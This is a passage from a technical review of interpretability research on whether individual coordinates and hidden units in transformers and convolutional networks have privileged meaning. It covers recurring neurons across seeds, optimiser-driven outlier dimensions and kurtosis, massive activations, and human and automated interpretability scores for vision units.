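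In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied the test to five GPT-2 Small models trained from different seeds. They called a unit universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. After 100,000 training steps, 4.74 per cent of units were universal, rising to 5.71 per cent after 300,000 steps, three quarters of the way through training. Most of the universal units had therefore appeared in the first quarter of training, whereas the residual gap in Pythia grew mainly later. With a threshold of 0.4, 11.33 per cent of units were universal after 300,000 steps.

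These percentages imply an average gap of at least 0.05 across all hidden units, as long as the remaining units match no worse on native axes than on rotated ones. A modest average can thus come from a minority of units that recur clearly. The gap of 0.021 in the residual stream could likewise come from about 30 of 768 coordinates with a gap of 0.5 each, or from a slight preference in all of them. Plotting the gap for each coordinate would distinguish these possibilities, which have very different implications for interpreting single coordinates.

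The percentages are also low compared with the moderate or high share of matching units that Yamins and Nayebi's theory suggests for hard tasks. In GPT-2 Small, about nine in ten hidden units fail even the looser threshold. This suggests the theorem's guarantee is weak in practice, but it doesn't refute the theorem, since real models are only approximately aligned and the measure ignores matches that rotated axes achieve equally well.

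Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for recurring hidden units in much larger models, including language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision transformers with up to 5 billion. They counted pairs of units that were each other's best match. In both kinds of model, the count grew as the total number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, ten times as many units means about four times as many recurring ones, so their share falls by 60 per cent.

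The vision results matter more for the prediction about transformers. Dravid and colleagues paired transformers that generate images with transformers trained in other ways, such as to match images with captions or to fill in missing parts of images. They found hidden units in both that responded to the same things at the same places in an image. So vision transformers can share hidden units even when their training objectives differ, as we would expect from Yamins and Nayebi's theory.

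However, two units can be each other's best match without being very alike. If the correlations between two equally large sets of units were independent random numbers, about half the units would belong to such pairs. Dravid and colleagues found very few pairs in untrained networks, and the growth with size disappeared when they scrambled which inputs went together, so the matching procedure alone doesn't explain their results. They didn't rotate a trained network in either control, so random axes might also produce some of the pairs.

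To explain the falling share, Dravid and colleagues propose a model in which features compete for units. The *r*th most important feature has an importance proportional to *r*^(−β), with β above 1. A network with *N* units has a total capacity proportional to *N* for separating features from one another, with diminishing returns for each feature. The best allocation therefore gives the most important features clean units and leaves the rest mixed. The number of features clean enough to recur grows as *N*^(1/β), so a power of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7. Every power between 0 and 1 corresponds to some β above 1, so a proper test of the model requires measuring β independently.

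Recurring hidden units might also explain the gap in the residual stream, which Yamins and Nayebi's theory does not predict. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a residual coordinate could inherit its tuning if most of its input came from a few hidden units that recur across models. The Adam optimiser may make this more likely by scaling each weight's update separately. They leave it to future work to check whether the coordinates with the strongest preference get their input from such units.

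### Why vision transformers might differ

Kapoor and colleagues found no gap in the residual stream of vision transformers, but their procedure differed in several ways from the one used for language models.

| | Kapoor and colleagues | de Varda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for each input | CLS token | Average over a sentence's tokens |
| Matching | One-to-one, same sign only | Best match, either sign, shared partners allowed |
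| Random rotations per layer | One, as described | Ten |
| Models | Copies of one design | 12 models from six families |

Some of these differences could turn a small gap into a null result, though nobody has shown that any of them did. The simplest candidate is the number of models and rotations. An average drop of 0.02 is easy to see when it appears in all 12 pairs, but it could go unnoticed in a single design with one rotation per layer.

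One-to-one matching could also hide a gap that comes from a few coordinates. If one coordinate is the best partner for 200 target units, it raises all 200 scores when coordinates can be reused, but only one score under one-to-one matching. Requiring matches to have the same sign matters too, because a coordinate's counterpart in another model may be reversed. de Varda and colleagues repeated their analysis with same-sign matching and reached the same conclusions, except that the gap became marginal in one brain experiment. The sign restriction alone therefore doesn't remove the gap in language models.

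The choice of vector could affect the results in either direction. A CLS token starts out the same for every image, so in early layers it varies only through what attention has added so far. If it varies along only a few directions, random axes will match about as well as native ones. Averaging over tokens can inflate the results, as it did when extreme tokens were included. De Varda and colleagues excluded those tokens and still found a gap, so the exclusion can't be why the two studies disagree.

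The vision transformers may also have trained too briefly. In Pythia, the gap grew most after 30,000 updates, by which point the model had processed 60 billion text tokens. The vision transformers processed only about 6 billion image tokens in total, though they made far more updates, about a million on ImageNet with 32 images each. It isn't clear whether to compare tokens or updates, since nobody knows what drives the late growth.

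Kapoor and colleagues matched pairs of Pythia models. Rotating one model in each pair would show whether their procedure can detect the gap in language models.

de Varda and colleagues consider a difference between language and vision themselves. They note that in sensory cortex and convolutional networks, which Khosla and colleagues studied, the native axes come much closer to the best rotation than in language models. They suggest that language may require more mixed codes, because the same vector has to support grammar, word meaning, discourse and reasoning at once.

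The vision transformer result counts against this explanation. If image data produced clean axes and language data produced mixed ones, vision transformers should have shown a larger gap than language models, but they showed a smaller one. The comparison with convolutional networks also changes the kind of unit as well as the subject matter. Comparing MLP hidden units would avoid this problem, and Dravid and colleagues found that the number of recurring hidden units grows at about the same rate in language models and vision transformers. A similar growth rate doesn't imply a similar share of recurring units, so language models may still mix their hidden units more.

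## Outlier dimensions and the optimiser

Before de Varda and colleagues linked the Adam optimiser to the rotation gap in language models, researchers had suspected it of causing outlier dimensions. These are the few residual coordinates that take much larger values than the rest, and finding them requires only a single network.

### A test for special axes

Kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. For the *d* coordinates of an activation vector with mean μ, it is

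average of (*x*ᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (*x*ᵢ − μ)²)².

A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and heavier tails give higher values. Suppose that 767 of a token's 768 residual coordinates are draws from a Gaussian with variance 1, and the last is 20. Ignoring the mean, which is close to zero, the average square is (767 + 400)/768, or 1.52. The average fourth power is (3 × 767 + 160,000)/768, or 211. The kurtosis is therefore 211/1.52², a little over 91.

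A random rotation spreads the large value over all the axes, so each receives about 20/√768, or 0.7. The largest coordinate would then typically be about 4, and the kurtosis about 3.

Elhage and colleagues chose this test because it works for any number of features. If a feature's direction is random, its contributions to the coordinates look like draws from a Gaussian, and a sum of such contributions is Gaussian too. A kurtosis well above 3, the value for a Gaussian, is therefore evidence that the native axes are special.

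The kurtosis can be 3 even when every axis has a clear meaning, as it would be if each of 768 units tracked its own feature and the features' strengths were Gaussian. A high kurtosis may come from very few axes. In the example, the kurtosis would still be about 91 however the other 767 coordinates were rotated among themselves.

### Ruling out other causes

Elhage and colleagues expected a strong feature to contribute only about 1/√*d* of its size to each of the *d* residual coordinates. They trained a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates, and ran it on about 131,000 tokens. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates went above 6 or below −6 at least once, which was their criterion for an outlier. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3 on the native axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

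LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outlier dimensions, because its gains and offsets act on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and multiplies all coordinates by the same gain. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

Numerical precision was another possible explanation. Computers lose digits when they add a small number to a large one, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features on separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues rotated all the weights of the trained model to match a random rotation of the residual stream. The loss, originally about 3.02 nats, increased by much less than it varies between random seeds, so the trained model's performance didn't depend on its original axes.

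Precision could still have mattered during training, so Elhage and colleagues trained a model with one rotation, shared by all layers, that is applied to each vector when a layer writes it to the residual stream and reversed when a layer reads it. With exact arithmetic, this is an ordinary transformer with its residual stream expressed in different coordinates, so the outliers should appear in the coordinates of the weights. If rounding in the residual stream caused the outliers, they should appear in the coordinates of the stream. They found a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream and heavy tails in the coordinates of the weights.

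Another model used a separate random rotation for every read and write. It also trained as well as the baseline, but it had only slight tails, even in the coordinates of the weights, and these were mostly in early layers. Large outliers therefore seem to require many layers that store their weights in the same coordinates.

Adam remained the most plausible cause because it adjusts each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues called this conclusion provisional, since they had not trained a model with a different optimiser and some unknown mechanism could also be involved.

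### What symmetry implies

Let θ be all the weights of a transformer, and let Rθ be the weights after a rotation R of its residual stream. Apart from the normalisation's gains and offsets, the architecture makes the loss the same for both: L(Rθ) = L(θ). Differentiating both sides gives Rᵀ∇L(Rθ) = ∇L(θ), and therefore ∇L(Rθ) = R∇L(θ). A step of gradient descent with learning rate η from the rotated weights is then

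Rθ − η∇L(Rθ) = R(θ − η∇L(θ)).

Two networks that start as rotated copies of each other and are trained on the same data therefore remain rotated copies throughout. Momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients, doesn't change this, because the average rotates too.

If the starting weights are Gaussian with equal variance in every coordinate, θ and Rθ are equally likely starting points. Gradient descent is then equally likely to produce a given trained network or any rotated copy of it. Almost all rotations of an activation vector have a kurtosis near 3, so the activations of almost all networks trained this way should too.

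The argument also implies that two transformers trained by gradient descent from different seeds should have unrelated residual axes, so matching them should show no rotation gap on average.

Adam breaks this symmetry. For each weight, it keeps a running average *m* of the gradient and a running average *v* of its square, and it changes the weight by −η*m*/(√*v* + ε), where ε is a small constant. On the first step, this moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about η, whatever the gradient's size. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 0), the step has length η. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.12, 2.12) and both weights move by η, so the step is 41 per cent longer. Adam can also change the direction of the step. For a gradient of (3, 0.3), gradient descent moves at about 6 degrees to the first axis, while Adam moves at 45 degrees.

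This shows that Adam can favour some axes over others, but it doesn't explain why Adam would produce a few very large coordinates. The last example even seems to show the opposite effect, since Adam enlarges the smaller component relative to the larger one. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) attributes the growth of outliers mainly to effects of higher order in the learning rate, which matter more when steps are large. In its experiments, smaller learning rates and a larger ε each reduced outliers. A larger ε makes the divisors for different weights more alike, which brings Adam closer to gradient descent.

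Adam's updates don't depend on the order of the coordinates, because reordering the weights only reorders their running averages. Which coordinates become outliers is therefore a matter of chance, and an outlier at coordinate 312 in one network is no reason to expect one at coordinate 312 in another.

### Replacing Adam

Training a 12-million-parameter transformer with Adam on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, raised its kurtosis above 100. The kurtosis stayed near 3 when the same model was trained using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. SGD took about 16 times as many steps, but both models reached the same loss, so the difference in kurtosis can't be due to one model having learned less.

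In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast in a 130-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 5.0 with SGD and momentum, and 3.2 with SGD alone. SGD with momentum also reached a lower perplexity than Adam (25.3 compared with 26.6), though it trained for eight times as long. A kurtosis of 5.0 is slightly higher than the symmetry argument predicts, so something else in the model or its training may distinguish the coordinates a little.

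Because SGD is so slow, Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. Each set of weights has its own rotation, so the method resembles Elhage and colleagues' model with independent rotations.

Kaul and colleagues combined OrthoAdam with a change to attention. An ordinary softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. Heads in language models often put this weight on the first token, and researchers call a token used this way an attention sink. Their softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator, which lets the weights add up to less than 1. The table gives their results for models with 130 million parameters.

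| Design | Change | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 22.9 | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 | Softmax-1 | 22.7 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 | Both | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 | None | 17.4 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2 | Softmax-1 | 17.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2 | OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
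| Llama 2 | Both | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam removed most of the outliers from ordinary tokens but few from the first token, while softmax-1 affected only the first token. Kaul and colleagues conclude that outliers and attention sinks are unrelated. The Llama 2 results don't fit this conclusion well, because OrthoAdam had no effect there without softmax-1. It is also unclear why the softmax should matter for the axes, since it doesn't act on individual residual coordinates.

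All the models in the table used a normalisation with a single gain for all coordinates. In shorter runs, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together gave a kurtosis of 3.0 with this normalisation, but 188 with LayerNorm and 381 with a normalisation that has separate gains. Replacing Adam may therefore not be enough to prevent outliers if the separate gains remain. Elhage and colleagues had found that removing these gains while keeping Adam isn't enough either.

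With all the changes, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had almost the same perplexity as the standard version, but its kurtosis for ordinary tokens was 3.0 rather than 351.9.

#### Optimisers that work on whole matrices

The SOAP optimiser runs Adam in coordinates that it calculates from the gradients, using a method from an earlier optimiser called Shampoo. For a weight matrix with gradient G, it keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG and uses their eigenvectors as axes for the matrix's two sides. If we rotate the residual stream by R, the gradient of a matrix that writes to it becomes RG, and GGᵀ becomes RGGᵀRᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the old ones rotated by R. The gradient keeps the same coordinates along these axes, so SOAP takes the same step, rotated by R.

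He et al. compared SOAP with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in language models with 125 million parameters. Their version of kurtosis calculates each coordinate's typical size over many inputs and measures how unequal these sizes are. It equals 1 if all coordinates are the same size, so its values aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Transformer block | Kurtosis, AdamW | Kurtosis, SOAP | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, SOAP |
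|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with LayerNorm | 61.4 | 5.1 | 15.40 | 14.80 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 14.99 | 14.65 |
| Without the usual normalisation | 12.0 | 1.2 | 14.96 | 14.71 |

SOAP reduced both outliers and prediction error in all three designs. The architecture also mattered, as the unnormalised block from He and colleagues had fewer outliers even with AdamW. Other models, however, developed outliers even when their normalisation had no trainable gains. Such normalisation treats all directions alike, so it can't select particular axes, but it seems to amplify the outliers that Adam produces.

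Muon, another recent optimiser, takes the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the running average of a matrix's gradients and sets all the singular values to 1, so the step is UVᵀ. Rotating the stream by R turns U into RU and the step into RUVᵀ, so Muon's step also rotates with the stream.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, used Muon to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They report an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. With numbers stored in only 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Outliers make such compression difficult because the few available values must cover a much larger range. But Park and colleagues also used a normalisation with a single gain and added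 a learned projection to the embeddings, so their result doesn't show how much Muon contributed by itself.

The effect of Muon is less consistent in fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks, but slightly higher kurtosis on another.

*S2D* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that the extreme values are mainly a preventable by-product of Adam and similar optimisers. Adam does seem to be the main reason they lie on particular residual coordinates, but softmax-1 and normalisation also affect how large they become. A redesigned transformer in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) likewise kept its kurtosis orders of magnitude below that of a Llama baseline.

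### Outliers in vision networks

He and colleagues also trained a ViT-Base with AdamW on ImageNet labels for 150 epochs. By their measure, the model's average kurtosis across layers peaked at about 20, then fell sharply and ended below that of their unnormalised block, which had peaked at about 4.5. With a kurtosis of 4, one coordinate out of 768 could still be about seven times as large as the others. Even so, language models of similar size, with much the same architecture and the same optimiser, had far higher kurtosis, so the data or the task must matter too.

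This may help explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no shared residual axes in similar vision transformers. If Adam has less effect on the coordinates of such networks, any rotation gap it causes might also be smaller. However, a network can have shared axes without outliers, so the low kurtosis doesn't rule them out.

The choice of optimiser affects outliers in image models. He et al. trained a residual MLP to classify CIFAR-10 images, a task on which SGD and Adam learned equally fast. Adam produced more outliers in every version they compared, with kurtosis peaking at around 40 in some layers.

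Massive activations are a more extreme kind of outlier. Sun and colleagues (2024) described them in language models, where a typical representation had fewer than ten, always in the same places and orders of magnitude larger than the other values. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports them in a small vision transformer trained on Imagenette, a small image dataset. The activations appeared in the CLS token in the first layers and persisted along the residual stream, but the neighbouring patch tokens did not have them.

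Kapoor and colleagues also used the CLS token, but a few massive activations may not have changed their scores much. If a coordinate has nearly the same value for every image, its size doesn't affect a correlation.

#### Long tokens and large coordinates

Some vision transformers also have outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually long vectors. These tokens don't necessarily indicate special axes, because a long vector's coordinates may all be similar in size.

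Darcet and colleagues found that outlier tokens occur mostly in uniform background areas, as Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) recount in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. These tokens contain information about the whole image but little about their own patch. Darcet and colleagues interpreted them as a kind of working memory and showed that adding blank tokens, called registers, during training keeps the outliers out of the image patches.

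Not all vision transformers have them. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found them in several small models as well as large ones, but not in DINO or the Base-sized DINOv2, both trained without labels.

Jiang and colleagues traced the outlier tokens in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten MLP hidden units in a single layer. They could move the outliers to any place in the image, or into an added blank token, by copying these units' activations there and setting them to zero elsewhere. Setting the units to zero everywhere reduced the model's zero-shot ImageNet performance by about 20 per cent.

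These hidden units lie on axes that the GELU fixes. Each one writes to the residual stream along its own direction, so the outlier tokens should share a few directions. Those directions need not align with residual coordinates, but in some image models they apparently do. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes massive activations at the same coordinates for every image position in transformers that generate images.

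Convolutional networks can have large outliers too. Fahradyan and colleagues found that a few channels of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 grew gradually larger from layer to layer. This is little evidence about Adam, because the ReLU already distinguishes the channels, so under the symmetry argument even plain gradient descent could favour some of them.

### Large values without content

An outlier dimension may be important to a network without carrying information about the input. According to Fahradyan and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found that setting massive activations to zero severely damaged a language model, but replacing them with their average over many inputs made almost no difference. The activations therefore worked like constants that the network adds to every input.

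Fahradyan and colleagues found that setting the four largest activations to zero reduced a small vision transformer's accuracy from 71.9 to 59.4 per cent and a small GPT's from 63.5 to 26.0 per cent. Removing four random activations had almost no effect. Zeroing alone can't show whether an activation carries information or is a constant that later layers depend on, so Sun and colleagues' comparison with the average is more informative.

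Attention sinks are one use for such a constant. A large fixed component in a token's key can give that token a high attention score for almost any query, so heads with nothing relevant to gather can attend to it. Which token becomes the sink seems fairly arbitrary. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens of a text attend to one another freely, the fifth became the sink instead of the first. In vision transformers, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that masking the outlier tokens made other tokens take over their role.

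Fahradyan and colleagues propose that massive activations also make networks less sensitive to small, deliberately misleading changes in the input. A ReLU unit with weights *w* and bias *b* switches on or off where *w*·*x* + *b* = 0. The distance from an input *x* to this boundary is |*w*·*x* + *b*|/‖*w*‖. A very large component of *x* can move it far from many of these boundaries, so that a small change no longer switches the units. In several kinds of network, robustness increased during training at about the same time as massive activations appeared.

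Neither use explains why the large values lie on single coordinates, since a large constant in any direction would work equally well. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) exploits this by rotating trained language models, which removes the outliers from the residual stream without changing the output. The network may need a large constant, while Adam causes it to lie on particular axes.

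*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* reports that the size of the massive activations in the image-generating transformers depends mainly on the current generation step, with a negligible effect from the text prompt. The coordinates with these activations therefore vary without representing what the picture is about.

Other outlier dimensions may carry some information. Puccetti and colleagues linked outliers in language models to how often each token occurs, as He and colleagues note. A coordinate that tracked word frequency could recur across seeds, since models trained on the same text are exposed to the same frequencies. It could then contribute to the rotation gap without representing grammar or meaning. De Varda and colleagues left out the extreme tokens, but a sentence's average vector could still reflect how common its words are. Removing the effect of word frequency before matching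 would test this.

Optimiser experiments could also test de Varda and colleagues' suggestion that residual coordinates inherit their tuning from MLP hidden units that recur across models. By the symmetry argument, recurring hidden units can't produce a rotation gap by themselves, because they could write to the residual stream in any direction. Something else has to align those directions with the coordinates. If Adam aligns them, transformers trained from different seeds with Muon or SOAP and a single normalisation gain should have no rotation gap in the residual stream, even if many of their hidden units still match.

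## What single units respond to, and what removing them does

Two early studies of convolutional networks disagreed about whether the images that activate a unit most reveal anything special about it.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues ranked images by the activation of a single unit and looked at the top few. They then did the same for a random direction *v* in the same layer, ranking the images by φ(*x*)·*v*, where φ(*x*) is the layer's activation vector for image *x*. The top images had a recognisable theme in both cases, so Szegedy and colleagues concluded that units are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

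In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a count. Their method, Network Dissection, uses images in which people have outlined about 1,200 concepts, such as colours, materials, object parts and objects. For each channel, they marked the 0.5 per cent of image positions where it responded most strongly, then divided the area that these marks shared with a concept's outlines by the total area that either covered. If the marks cover 100 pixels, the outlines of dogs cover 300, and 40 pixels belong to both, the result is 40/360, or 0.11. They counted a channel as a detector for a concept if the result exceeded 0.04. Fewer concepts had a detector after a random rotation of AlexNet's fifth layer.

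Both results can be correct because the first test is much easier to pass than the second. Images of the same kind tend to have similar activation vectors, so the images furthest along any direction usually belong to a few kinds. The top nine images for a random direction may therefore all be dogs, even if the direction responds weakly to most other dogs and strongly to many things that aren't dogs. Network Dissection would detect this because it measures the overlap across all images. A count can also show that one set of axes is somewhat better than another, which is hard to judge from a few examples.

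Network Dissection misses any unit that responds to a pattern outside its labelled concepts. But this limitation applies to rotated axes too, so it can't easily explain why they did worse. The rotation result is good evidence that AlexNet's individual channels match meaningful content better than rotated axes do, as one might expect in a layer with a ReLU.

### How well people understand the units

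The most recent human measurements cover current vision transformers, but mostly not their individual units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from each model's final patch tokens. For each direction, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, heatmaps of where it responded, and a synthetic image. In one task, they clicked where they expected a response in a new image. In another, they described what the direction represented. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

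The clicking task is scored from 0 to 100, where 50 is chance. A ViT-B trained on labels had a median score of 86.0, and a smaller ViT-S scored 80.3. CLIP and DINOv3 scored just under 80, while SigLIP scored 71.4 and DINOv2 71.0. People understood the directions in the newer models less well than those in a supervised model of the same size. Across the six models, the score was strongly related to how compact the responses were within an image, but not to accuracy on any of three vision tasks.

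These scores can't show whether the native axes are privileged. If we rotated a model's 768 coordinates and its learned directions together, each direction would respond to the same images as before, and no score would change. Colin and colleagues chose learned directions because they considered individual neurons too polysemantic, and did not compare the two in this experiment.

A pilot on 80 DINOv2 neurons produced an average score of 0.5555. That would be only slightly better than chance on either the clicking task or the older two-choice task described below, but the paper doesn't specify which task was used. It also calls the 80 items neurons in one place and features in another. The score is therefore weak evidence that DINOv2's coordinates are hard to interpret.

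#### Nine models and a two-choice task

The largest human study of actual units, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), tested 767 units from nine models. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

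With natural images as examples, participants answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison, but most differences between models were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of at least 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and they found none that large.

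The high scores also depended on an easy task, in which the two new images were among the most and least activating in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two ResNets, one trained with CLIP, using less extreme images, with the strongly activating ones near the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Performance dropped sharply. About 12,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images activate a unit above its 99th percentile, so people who could explain a unit's top few images often couldn't predict its response to thousands of others that also activated it strongly.

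Colin and colleagues found another problem with the task when they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range. These images show almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so participants should have done no better than chance. But they were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, apparently because the weakly activating examples helped them rule out one of the answers.

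In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines and concluded that the order reverses, since ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own. But ResNet-50's higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain gives 23/40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 for ViT-B/32, both about 0.57. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to think either network's units are easier to understand.

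Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes that features align with units, and that participants doing better than chance doesn't rule out other ways of storing features. They didn't compare units with random directions. Given Szegedy and colleagues' result, a random direction might well score far above 50 per cent too, so a score of 80 per cent doesn't establish that units are privileged.

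#### An automated score for 70 million units

A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new images, they calculated its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If these differences are Δ₊ for the correct image and Δ₋ for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

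σ((Δ₊ − Δ₋)/0.16),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For example, if Δ₊ is 0.15 and Δ₋ is −0.05, the probability is σ(1.25), or 0.78. The formula in the paper multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing, but then no score could exceed about 0.65, so this is presumably a misprint. The final score for a unit is the average over 20 such choices.

The scores' correlation with people's was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units, where noise in the human data limits the correlation to 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to pick the untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 predicted to be easiest and hardest, and new participants found them easy or hard as predicted.

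They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, so most of the difference between models came from their worst units. In some models the scores formed two groups, one just above 0.5. A model that averages 0.80 could therefore have mostly moderately clear units, or many clear units and a sizeable group that nobody can interpret.

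More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have slightly lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports a different pattern using other automated measures, such as how clear and similar a unit's example images are. Vision transformers usually had lower interpretability, as did smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. The relation between accuracy and interpretability therefore seems to depend on the measure. Neither study shows how random directions would score.

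One result from the 835-model study suggests that 0.5 is the wrong baseline. The units of an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance even though the network had learned nothing, apparently because many responded to colour. Part of any unit's score may therefore come from images with similar colours being easy to group, which would also raise the score of a random direction in a trained network. After one epoch of training, the average rose to about 0.93, then fell gradually as accuracy improved.

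The missing comparison between native and rotated axes would be easy to run, because the automated score works for any direction. One could rotate a layer at random, find the top and bottom images for each axis, and recalculate the scores. The score uses weakly activating images, so it may share the human task's problem of allowing answers by elimination, but this would help both the native and rotated axes.

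#### Which units the scores describe

The comparisons between architectures also depend on where researchers looked.

| Study | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers | Random directions compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, human task | Channels after convolutions, normalisations and residual additions; in GoogLeNet, the last layers of each block | Feed-forward layers | No |
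| Zimmermann and colleagues, automated score | Channels in all but the first and last layers | Linear layers | No |
| Colin and colleagues, main experiment | None | Learned directions in the final output | No |

It is not entirely clear which axes the units in the transformer entries lie on. In a feed-forward part, the first linear layer produces hidden units and the second produces residual coordinates. The automated study places its transformer units in the linear layers "in each attention head", but it also refers to the human study's choice of layers, which was the feed-forward part. If the sample mixes hidden units with coordinates from the residual stream or the attention heads, a single average for a vision transformer could hide a large difference between axes that the architecture fixes and axes that can rotate freely.

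### Synthetic images for hidden units

Feature visualisation gives some evidence of such a difference. Researchers start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase a unit's activation. Without restrictions, this often produces high-frequency patterns that mean nothing to people. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, therefore penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. At each step they also shifted the image, altered its colours and added noise, so that the image would have to activate the unit even when slightly changed.

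Ghiasi and colleagues applied this method to several parts of ViT-B/16, summing each coordinate's activation over all patches. The MLP hidden units, measured after the GELU, produced recognisable pictures. Early units responded most strongly to edges and textures, and later ones to object parts and whole objects. The coordinates of queries, keys and values produced mostly high-frequency patterns, which looked much the same in early and late layers. They then used the method on hidden units in 38 vision transformers of various designs.

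They also checked the visualisations against real photographs. The visualisation for one unit in the fifth layer looked like gravel. The ImageNet photograph that activated this unit most showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the unit responded to the patches with gravel but not to those with the lizard. In a transformer trained with CLIP, other units responded to more abstract themes, such as music or death, across images that looked quite different.

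Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from width. The hidden layer has four times as many coordinates as the queries, keys and values, so it can keep more features apart. The automated scores loosely support this, since wider convolutional and linear layers tended to have more interpretable units. But the earlier symmetry argument also predicts the difference, because the GELU fixes the axes of the hidden units while nothing fixes those of the queries, keys and values.

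A small transformer could show whether width or the GELU is the main reason that MLP hidden units are easier to visualise than queries. The smallest version of DeiT, one of the designs that Ghiasi and colleagues visualised, has 192 residual coordinates and 768 hidden units in each MLP, as many as ViT-B/16 has query coordinates in each block. These hidden units should be about as hard to visualise as ViT-B/16's queries if width is the main reason, and much easier if the GELU is.

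The evidence is less firm than the pictures make it seem. Ghiasi and colleagues judged the visualisations by eye and, like Szegedy and colleagues, had no numerical score. They also didn't visualise random directions in the hidden layer, the comparison that would test its native axes directly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel decided not to use the method in their human study. They argued that it adds so much noise to the image that it amounts to a random search, and that reducing the noise made the pictures unintelligible again.

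#### The CLS token before the last layer

Kapoor and colleagues used the CLS token in their matching test of vision transformers because it gathers information from the whole image, but Ghiasi and colleagues found that it does so mainly in the last layer. They prevented the patches from attending to the CLS token in the first 11 layers of ViT-B/16, then inserted a CLS vector that was the same for every image. The network still classified 78.61 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 84.20 per cent normally.

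In the first 11 layers, Kapoor and colleagues were therefore matching the coordinates of a token that the network barely needs. The patch tokens carry most of the information that the later layers need. If training gives some residual coordinates a consistent meaning, that meaning might be much easier to detect in the patch tokens. Matching patch tokens from the same position in each image would be a fairer test of the residual stream before the last layer.

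#### Coordinates of the patch embedding

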